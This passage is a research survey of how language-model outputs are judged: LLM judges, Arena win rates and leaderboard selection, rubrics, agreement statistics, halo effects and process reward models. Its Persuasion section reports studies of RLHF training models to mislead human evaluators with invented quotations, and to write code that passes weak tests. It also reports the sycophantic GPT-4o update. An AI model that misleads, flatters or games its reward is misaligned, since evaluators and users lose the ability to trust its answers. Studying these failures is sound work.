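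Judges also fail for reasons other than style. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell correct formal proofs, written in a language that a computer can check, from incorrect ones. When the incorrect proof was verbose, Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 60% of the time and GPT-5.2 36%. When it differed from a correct proof only by a minimal change, they did worse, at 46% and 26%, so verbosity wasn't their main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on verbose proofs, at 10%, than on minimal changes, at 46%. A judge may reward the wrong answer because it favors the presentation, or because it can't find the error and has little but presentation to go on.

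Telling the judge to put accuracy first may not change the total score much. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this on the current version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 judging a fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The new instructions made factual and technical accuracy the main criterion, even where the other answer was more helpful. The total score moved by 0.49 points, well within the noise. Verdicts changed between win, tie and loss on 26.9% of prompts, but repeating the original instructions also changed 21.2%. The accuracy instruction therefore had a real but small effect on individual verdicts, and the changes largely cancelled out. Without known answers, one can't tell whether the changed verdicts were better.

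Agreement with human labels also does not prove that a judge is measuring the intended quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges that were blind to that quality, and they still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets.

The other remedy, called style control, adds terms for formatting to the length regression. Yorke notes that it is now part of Arena-Hard's official setup. It can adjust for features that a program can count, such as headings, but an authoritative tone is much harder to count.

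### Persuasion

A well-written wrong answer can do more harm than a badly written one, because readers are more likely to believe it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised their style and language, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, and some cited statutes that don't exist. A reader without legal training would mostly notice the good style and language.

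Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training could raise human approval without improving the answers. They measured how often people approved single answers as correct, rather than a win rate, but the same concern applies to both.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, and required the model to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered the questions, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. The team fine-tuned each model on good examples, then applied reinforcement learning.

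The study used three rewards. For question answering, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of answers with arguments, and another on Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the team based the reward on how people checked programs in a pilot, where evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. It correlated with the human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

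The team then recruited 35 evaluators for the questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 for the programs, all computing or engineering students with Python experience. Evaluators had 3 minutes per question, with the passage at hand, and 10 minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning. For each task, they judged answers to 250 problems from both versions of the model.

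| | Questions, ratings-based reward | Questions, Arena-based reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the ratings-based reward, evaluators judged correctness less accurately than if they had flipped a coin. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. It also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training.

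The original question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its evaluator could easily find the fault.

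When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward. The result applies to ordinary preference training only to the extent that ordinary rewards are similarly flawed.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll dispute the paper's evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The language model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training mainly taught the language model to be persuasive. When they ran the original code themselves, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the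 time.

They then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward and a newer Llama 3.1 model, this time giving both the language model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To see which change mattered, they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Access to the full passages therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but some of the original result may have depended on the older model or other details.

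*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team says that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that withholding the passage imitates a person with no time to check a long document. That situation is realistic, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

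The ICLR Blogposts replication covers one of the three setups and doesn't repeat the human study. The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. There is decent evidence that training on a couple of easy tests teaches a small model to write programs that fool a person who has ten minutes to check them. The evidence that Arena votes teach a model to argue for wrong answers is now weak. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the human study with a current model, whose errors may be harder to spot but also rarer.

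On April 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

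Before the release, results looked good in both OpenAI's standard evaluations and its A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and track measures such as their ratings and their choices in side-by-side comparisons. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had reacted well. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

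OpenAI hasn't said by how much users preferred the update, so we can't tell from this case how far a win rate can mislead. Sycophancy is also a different fault from getting facts wrong, though a model that endorses a user's mistaken belief commits both. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first short statement, blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. A defender of preference data could fairly say that the same users might have voted differently after a month. OpenAI drew a stronger conclusion and now promises to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good.

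### Picking the best of many versions

A published score can also rise without any change in the answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled Arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. A company could test such models privately and publish the score of only one.

Suppose a developer submits N variants that are all equally good. Each gets a score equal to its true value plus an error from the limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, the highest score exceeds the true value on average by

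σ · E[ max(Z₁, …, Z_N) ]

where each Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten variants should therefore score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. An error of 15 points is worth little in a single matchup, since it turns an even chance into 52%. But it can carry a model past several rivals where scores are close.

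Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals around the two copies' scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise by choosing the higher score. The intervals of roughly 21 points either way imply a standard error of about 11, close to the value in the example.

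The dispute over the size of the effect is more serious. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. With that many decisive votes between equal models, the standard error would be about 6 points and the formula would give a gain of about 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

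LMArena also says that the bias fades as new votes come in. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena promises to label the model's score provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. How quickly the bias fades depends on whether the old votes still count. If a developer picked the best of ten variants on 1,200 votes each, the bias would be about 15 points. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce it to about 6 points, while counting only the new votes would eliminate it.

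The variants usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. On Arena, the best model is the one voters prefer, so repeated selection can favour the traits they like, regardless of correctness. The Decoder reports that Meta admitted entering a version of Llama 4 that it had optimized for Arena. The ordinary version, Maverick, did significantly worse.

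Training on Arena data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, keeping total training the same, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that a judge model picks the winners on Arena-Hard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

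### When style is part of the answer

Voters can have good reasons to prefer a response for qualities other than correctness. If someone asks for help with a condolence letter, tone is most of what they need, and a judge is right to mark down sarcasm. Similarly, a voter who prefers readable code may be choosing code that is easier to check and repair. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programs in which evaluators could find the mistakes were the clearly organized ones.

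A correction for length can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. The regression compares answers as if they were equally long, but users read them at their actual length. If a model writes longer answers to questions with several parts, it may win because it covers every part. The regression attributes some of those wins to length and then sets the length term to zero, so the model loses part of the credit for being complete. Soumik tested 25 pairs in which one answer was a cut-off version of the other, and all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Those preferences are correct, but a length correction would discount some of them.

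The same applies to formatting. A numbered list makes installation steps easier to follow but may make an apology sound impersonal. A single term for lists gives both the same adjustment, whether or not the list helps.

Evaluators who report both the raw and the corrected win rate don't have to decide in advance which is right. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on length or formatting, and readers can check some of the affected answers to judge whether the extra text is useful. A company choosing a model to write to its customers might reasonably use the raw win rate. If the model were going to review contracts, the company would need someone to check its answers whichever win rate it used.

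## Scoring answers against named criteria

A grader who uses a rubric scores correctness, completeness and presentation separately, and so must judge correctness even when the presentation stands out more. The accuracy of the correctness score depends on how the criteria are written and who applies them.

### Choosing the criteria and the scale

In *FLASK*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) built an early rubric for general requests. They collected 1,740 prompts from 122 data sets and defined 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, completeness, conciseness and readability. Few prompts need all 12, so GPT-4 picked the three that mattered most for each prompt. A person or a judge model then read the prompt, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and scored the answer on each of the three skills from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what each score meant.

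Averaging the scores by skill gives a profile of each model. On a sample of 200 prompts, two small open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, trailed GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard much further on logic and knowledge than on other skills. An overall score would have shown their developers that the models were behind, but not which skills had the largest gaps.

The finer scores also matched human judgment slightly better. GPT-4's skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.680 with those of ten human graders, compared with 0.641 when GPT-4 gave a single overall score. Removing only the descriptions of what each score means lowered the correlation to 0.646. Removing only the reference answer lowered it to 0.516, so the reference answer helped much more than the descriptions.

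The number of points on the scale seems to make little difference. For ratings of chatbot conversations, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that judges were slightly more reliable on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, and that seven points brought no consistent gain. The labels on the points can matter more. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had judges rate how toxic sentences were. On a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings were too high by an average of 0.31 points, probably because the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

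### Criteria written for one prompt

With a general criterion such as correctness, the grader has to work out what might be wrong. In the median example, a criterion written for the prompt, such as "returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]", would reveal Answer A's fault with a yes-or-no check. Ye and colleagues used prompt-specific criteria for their 89 hardest prompts. GPT-4 drafted up to five questions for each prompt, and people removed duplicates and irrelevant questions.

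Recent benchmarks rely heavily on criteria of this kind, often written by experts. *ProfBench* (2025) contains more than 7,000 answer-criterion pairs in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. The people who wrote the criteria work in these fields and have a PhD, an MBA or equivalent experience. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-5, scored 65.9%. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, the grader marks each criterion as met or not met. With such criteria, a grader can catch an answer that sounds sensible but doesn't mention the symptoms that call for emergency care.

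Criteria written by a model would be much cheaper than criteria written by experts, but the results are worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, cites a benchmark on which judges were about 27% more accurate with experts' criteria than with a model's.

A good rubric can also greatly improve a judge model. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tests models on long financial tasks. A judge's scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. The first figure may be low partly because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for scoring quality. Even with the rubric, the judge was well behind human graders, whose scores correlated with the lead expert's at 0.965.

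To get a total, evaluators usually add up the points and divide by the maximum. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, also deducts points for harmful or wrong statements:

score = 100 × (points earned − points deducted) / maximum points

Suppose a question has three criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a deduction of 10 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that earns 16 points but recommends a dangerous dose ends up with 6 of 20 points, or 30%. A safe answer that meets only the 6-point criterion gets the same score. Readers can't tell from the total which answer is dangerous unless the evaluator also publishes the criterion scores.

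### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A grader can score each answer separately or decide which of two answers better meets each criterion. Scoring answers separately can show that both are bad, and it needs only one round of grading per model.

Judge models are less consistent when they rate on a scale than when they choose between options. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording, and repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judges' ordinary inconsistency. Rewording changed verdicts most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The effect was about three times as large as on any of the other tasks, in which judges chose between two passages or responses, or said whether a statement was true. Coherence remained the least stable task when the team reduced its scale to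 two values, so the larger number of options does not fully explain the difference.

Noise in the ratings can easily exceed the differences researchers want to measure. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the noise in benchmark scores at 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published results it examined was 0.28 points. Replacing the judge models with people would not solve the problem, because in a matched comparison the models were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

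### Agreement beyond chance

Before using a judge model on thousands of criteria, evaluators usually check its verdicts against experts' on a sample. The share of verdicts that match is misleading if most criteria get the same verdict. Suppose the judge model and an expert each mark 85% of criteria as met, and their verdicts match on 80%. If each gave verdicts independently at random in those proportions, both would say "met" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of criteria and "not met" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they would match on 74.5% by chance.

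Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. κ is this low because each judge marks 15 of the 100 criteria as not met, but they agree on only five of those. A judge that marked every criterion as met without reading the answer would agree with either of them on 85% of the criteria, more than the 80% on which they agree with each other, but its κ with either would be 0.

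Macro-F1 deals with the same problem in another way. For each verdict, evaluators calculate

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

and then average the values for "met" and "not met". In the example, F1 is 0.88 for "met" and 0.33 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.61. The judge that never read the answers would get 0.46.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses this figure to decide whether an automated grader is acceptable. Three senior physicians in China independently judged whether 159 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro met each criterion, and their majority vote became the reference. The grader was acceptable if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own values, or if its 95% interval included their average. Comparing the grader with individual physicians is sensible, because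 experts disagree too. But the interval test makes a grader easier to approve when the sample is smaller, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

High agreement can also hide disagreement about what the rubric means. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 judge models grade the same 15 exam answers under the official grading rules. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two graders. On the ten answers where the rules determined the grade, alpha was 0.75 for both the examiners and the judge models.

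The other five answers were all to one question. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the rules don't cover that case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the higher range, and none consistently gave scores in the lower one. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. The models agreed more because they had settled an open question in the same way, which doesn't make their reading right. The study had only one disputed question and one dissenting examiner, so it can't show how common this is. But it shows a risk in choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel's average, since that favours whichever reading most of the panel holds.

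### Equally accurate judges with different errors

Two judges can be about equally accurate and still give a model quite different scores if one tends to accept wrong answers and the other to reject right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this with ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They gave the judges 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard exam questions, along with the reference answers, and had them mark each one correct or incorrect. They ran each judge with three prompts, from a bare instruction to detailed rules with examples, and at two levels of reasoning effort.

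The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the least accurate combination of model, prompt and effort still managed 92.7%. Less reasoning effort made no difference. But the kind of error varied a great deal. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes, here meaning wrong answers that the judge accepted. The detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge model moved it by up to 56.1 points. Their error counts can be converted into averages for one pass through the 600 answers:

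| | Leniency | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, all ten models | 81.3% | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Detailed prompt, all ten models | 52.4% | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, all prompts | 97.2% | 34.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all prompts | 41.1% | 10.8 | 15.5 |

The detailed prompt prevented about four false passes in each run but added more than seven false fails, so the judges became stricter but not more accurate. The choice of judge model affects the final score more than the prompt does. Gemini 3.7 Flash would overestimate the share of correct answers by about 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra would underestimate it by about 0.8 points, a gap of 6.4 points on identical answers. Gemini's leniency may partly reflect a bias toward its own model family, since another Gemini model wrote the answers.

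The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. When at least 90% of the combinations gave the same verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as the truth, so an error shared by nearly all the judges would count as correct. They determined the right verdict by hand only for the remaining 47 answers, on which the judges were right 64.4% of the time.

### Whether the separate scores are separate

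A grader who likes an answer's tone may therefore also give it high marks for completeness and correctness. This is the halo effect, in which one impression influences every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who described it in people's ratings in 1920. If the effect is strong, scores on five criteria contain little more information than a single score.

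The simplest way to test for overlap between criteria is to calculate how closely their scores move together. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* for four judges on Arena-Hard, with scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. They also used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could account for the correlations. A criterion's loading on a hidden variable measures how strongly the two are linked. Distinct criteria should load mainly on different variables, but these often loaded on the same ones.

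Feuer and colleagues then tested whether the criterion scores accounted for the judges' overall verdicts. They fitted a regression that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ · correctness + b₂ · completeness + … + b₅ · style + error

A version that also used squares and products of the scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's figure was still 71%. A halo effect can't explain this, because an impression that influenced all five scores should have influenced the verdict as well. Either these judges based their verdicts on something outside the rubric, or the verdicts were largely noise. The judges are all old or small models, and a current one may well follow its rubric more closely.

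High correlations don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. People who write grammatically in a foreign language, for example, tend to have larger vocabularies. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined how judge models grade language learners' writing. A judge's overall scores correlated strongly with human scores for separate aspects of the writing, sometimes more strongly than the judge's own scores for those aspects did. So even a close match with human grammar scores doesn't show that a judge is measuring grammar.

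To isolate the halo, an evaluator has to remove the part of the correlation that comes from real differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for 12 judge models and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, using a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form:

log-odds of a higher score = quality of the essay − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion

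The model predicts each score from these three terms, and the residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument, the residuals are correlated, which suggests a halo effect.

When Sunkavalli compared judge models with two human graders on the same scoring guides, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone grader. Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained human graders, but the models and the people had used different guides. Asking for each criterion in a separate call halved the models' halo, but an essay with five criteria then needed five calls. Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring criteria one at a time, which changed the scores a lot but not the ranking of the models being scored.

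Severity was a bigger problem than halo in the essay study. The judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most generous judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing a judge with a newer version from the same family moved scores by up to 133 points, a shift that a developer who changed judges between two tests could mistake for progress. Adjusting a judge's scores to match hand scores on 30 to 100 of the essays removes most of the error that such an adjustment can remove.

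### What people prefer but can't put into words

Graders can only apply criteria that someone has written down. Readers may agree that one story is more gripping than another without being able to state a rule that would pick it out. A defender of win rates can therefore argue that votes capture unstated preferences that rubrics miss.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much is lost. They gathered 317 million existing human judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as upvotes on stories, acceptances of research papers and decisions to merge code into a project. From these they built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they compared two predictors. The first used automatic checks and written criteria scored by a judge model. The second, the full model, used these too but was also trained on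 the texts themselves, so it could learn patterns that nobody had described.

Each predictor's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. In predicting upvotes for Reddit stories, the criteria and checks reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria and checks therefore captured 0.165 of the 0.292 that the full model gained over guessing, or 57%. By field, the share was at least 85% for code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humour, creative writing and peer review. On individual tasks, the share they missed was as high as 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. The gap also depended on who chose the preferred texts, and there was none for stories that experts had picked for best-of lists.

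Missed criteria seem to explain little of the full model's lead. The team used four automated methods to find criteria, and on the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. Based on how often new searches still found new criteria, they estimate that endless searching would raise it to 0.668. An ideal judge model would add at most 0.031 on any task. The lead doesn't seem to come from irrelevant clues, such as the time of posting, either. After the team tested for these, a gap of 34% to 43% remained on the Reddit task.

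Spangher and colleagues conclude that the other explanations they tested don't account for the gap, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. Part of the gap may arise because a judge model scoring a criterion reads one text at a time, whereas the full model had trained on many texts from the same source and had more to compare each one with. When two people examined texts that scored much higher with the full model than on the criteria, 22% stood out in comparison with other texts, mostly for their novelty.

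On a mathematics forum, programs that checked correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Scores on written criteria, such as whether every step had a justification, predicted acceptance better, with an AUC of about 0.65. This gap concerns which answers people chose, and those may not have been the good ones.

Still, the gap matters for predicting preferences. In 16 tasks, people had chosen one text from a group, such as one answer to a question. In 13 of these tasks, the full model's top-ranked text matched their choice more often than the criteria's top-ranked text did. The full model's advantage was 6.7 percentage points for accepted answers in mathematics and 17.1 for the papers that other researchers cited most.

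Giving a judge model criteria can even make it worse at predicting people's votes. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,785 pairs of programs for tasks such as web pages and games. People had voted for one program in each pair or called a tie. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, received the code and, where available, the output or screenshots.

| How the judge decided | Agreement with human votes |
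|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Model-written criteria, each program scored alone (five methods) | 48.1% to 55.0% |
| Model-written criteria, programs compared on each | 61.8% |
| One overall comparison, with guidance drawn from other human votes | 64.4% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

All five methods that scored the programs separately did worse than the plain comparison. Two web pages that both meet the criterion "has a clear layout" may get equal scores when scored separately, even though people can easily see which layout is clearer. Switching the best of the five methods to side-by-side comparison raised agreement from 55.0% to 61.8%, slightly above the plain comparison.

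The full method also splits criteria on which the programs tie into finer ones, and discards any verdict that changes when the programs swap places. It gives the judge written guidance on what voters care about, which another model wrote by comparing the judge's reasons with votes on separate examples. Much of the gain comes from this guidance, since adding it to the plain comparison already gives 64.4%. The criteria and the other steps add about two points. Some of what rubrics miss can therefore be put into words by examining where the judge and the voters disagree.

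A model wrote the criteria behind these results, so an expert's rubric might do better. The test also treats the human vote as correct, so a judge whose criteria exposed a fault voters missed would lose a point.

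## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A rubric can include "sound reasoning" as a criterion, but the grader then has to decide what that means. It could mean that each step is valid, or that the steps together are enough to establish the answer. It could also mean that the model used those steps to reach its answer, which researchers call faithfulness. These three properties differ from one another and from the correctness of the final answer.

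### Two wrong steps and a right answer

Suppose someone has 12 boxes of 6 pens and gives a quarter of the pens away. That makes 72 pens, of which 18 go and 54 remain. A model asked how many are left writes:

1. 12 × 6 = 74
2. A quarter of the pens is 20
3. 74 − 20 = 54

The total and the quarter are both 2 too high, so the errors cancel in the subtraction. The trace therefore gets full marks for final-answer accuracy. Its share of valid steps is one in three, because only the subtraction is right. The first error is at step 1.

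These measures can rank traces differently. Suppose another model also starts with 74 but then correctly calculates a quarter of that as 18.5 and ends with 55.5 pens. Its answer is wrong, but two of its three steps are valid given what came before. The first error is at step 1 in both traces, so its position doesn't distinguish them.

All three measures can also miss a fault. "12 × 6 = 72, so 54 pens are left" contains no false statement, but it leaves out the quarter, so the steps aren't enough to reach 54. If a note in the prompt gave the answer as 54, a model might copy the number and then write out a flawless calculation, and checking that calculation wouldn't reveal that the answer came from the note.

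### Scoring every step

The reward models described earlier score a whole answer, whereas a process reward model scores each step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the score as

r(c_t = 1 | x, y₁, …, y_t)

This is the probability that step y_t is correct, given the problem x and all the steps so far. Developers usually train such a model on traces labeled with the first wrong step.

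Some process reward models estimate the probability that the trace will eventually reach the right answer, rather than whether a step is correct. Developers can create labels for this without human annotators by having a model complete the trace several times from a given step and counting how often it succeeds. The two kinds of score can disagree. If six of eight continuations from "12 × 6 = 74" correct the error and arrive at 54, the right answer, the step gets 0.75 although it is false.

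Steps after an error are hard to label. The subtraction in the pens trace is correct arithmetic on wrong numbers, so annotators could reasonably call it right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this choice by labelling prefixes, meaning everything up to and including a given step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so all three prefixes of the pens trace count as wrong.

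Process reward models also often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). The paper attributes this partly to the training labels. Correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the data because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first decisive error. For example, a solution that first goes wrong at step 8 supplies seven correct steps and one incorrect one.

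### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires a judge to identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The judge doesn't have to score every step, so there is no need to decide how to grade the steps after an error. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to mathematics problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Because it counts these omissions as errors, the benchmark partly tests whether the steps suffice.

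The team first had a model divide the solutions into steps of similar size, because some solutions came in many fragments and others in long paragraphs. Consistent step size matters even more for the share of valid steps. If the pens trace were a single sentence, it would count as one wrong step, and its share of valid steps would be zero.

Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, with a reference solution available. Three annotators examined each solution, and the team added up to two more if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators gave the same result, so the remaining cases are probably clearer than average. Even so, for flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time.

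The benchmark's score combines a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with its accuracy on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that locates the error exactly in 60% of flawed solutions and approves 90% of sound ones scores 0.72, while one that approves everything scores 0. In the original tests, process reward models did worse than general models prompted to critique each step, especially on problems harder than those in common training sets.

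Researchers still use the benchmark. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5. In its comparison, a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1, while a model trained with large-scale supervision of individual steps did best.

### How often right answers rest on bad arguments

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticizes mathematics benchmarks for usually giving credit for a final value without requiring an argument for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly criticizes science benchmarks for letting models take shortcuts. How much this matters depends on how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning.

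Zheng and colleagues' annotations give one estimate. These are the shares of solutions with a right final answer that contained at least one wrong step:

| Source of the problems | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

Training that rewards only final answers would reward all of these solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, except that it was also rewarded for format. The models that produced these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well make fewer errors on the same problems.

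A wrong step doesn't always undermine the answer, though. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or was explicitly repaired. Seven errors concerned supplementary claims, and another seven were calculation slips that couldn't change the answer. Only two traces had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a parameter of a violin rises or falls when a mute is placed on the bridge. The model's argument failed, but its answer was correct because the added mass lowers the parameter.

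If the proportion of two in 24 also held for the Omni-MATH solutions, only about 4% of the right answers would rest on a failed argument, instead of 51.8%. The models and tasks differ too much for 4% to be a reliable estimate, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which errors count.

Requiring a full proof is a stricter test than checking the final answer, and it can show differences between models that final answers miss. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 human-checked proofs written by language models. When a right answer counted only if the proof was also correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

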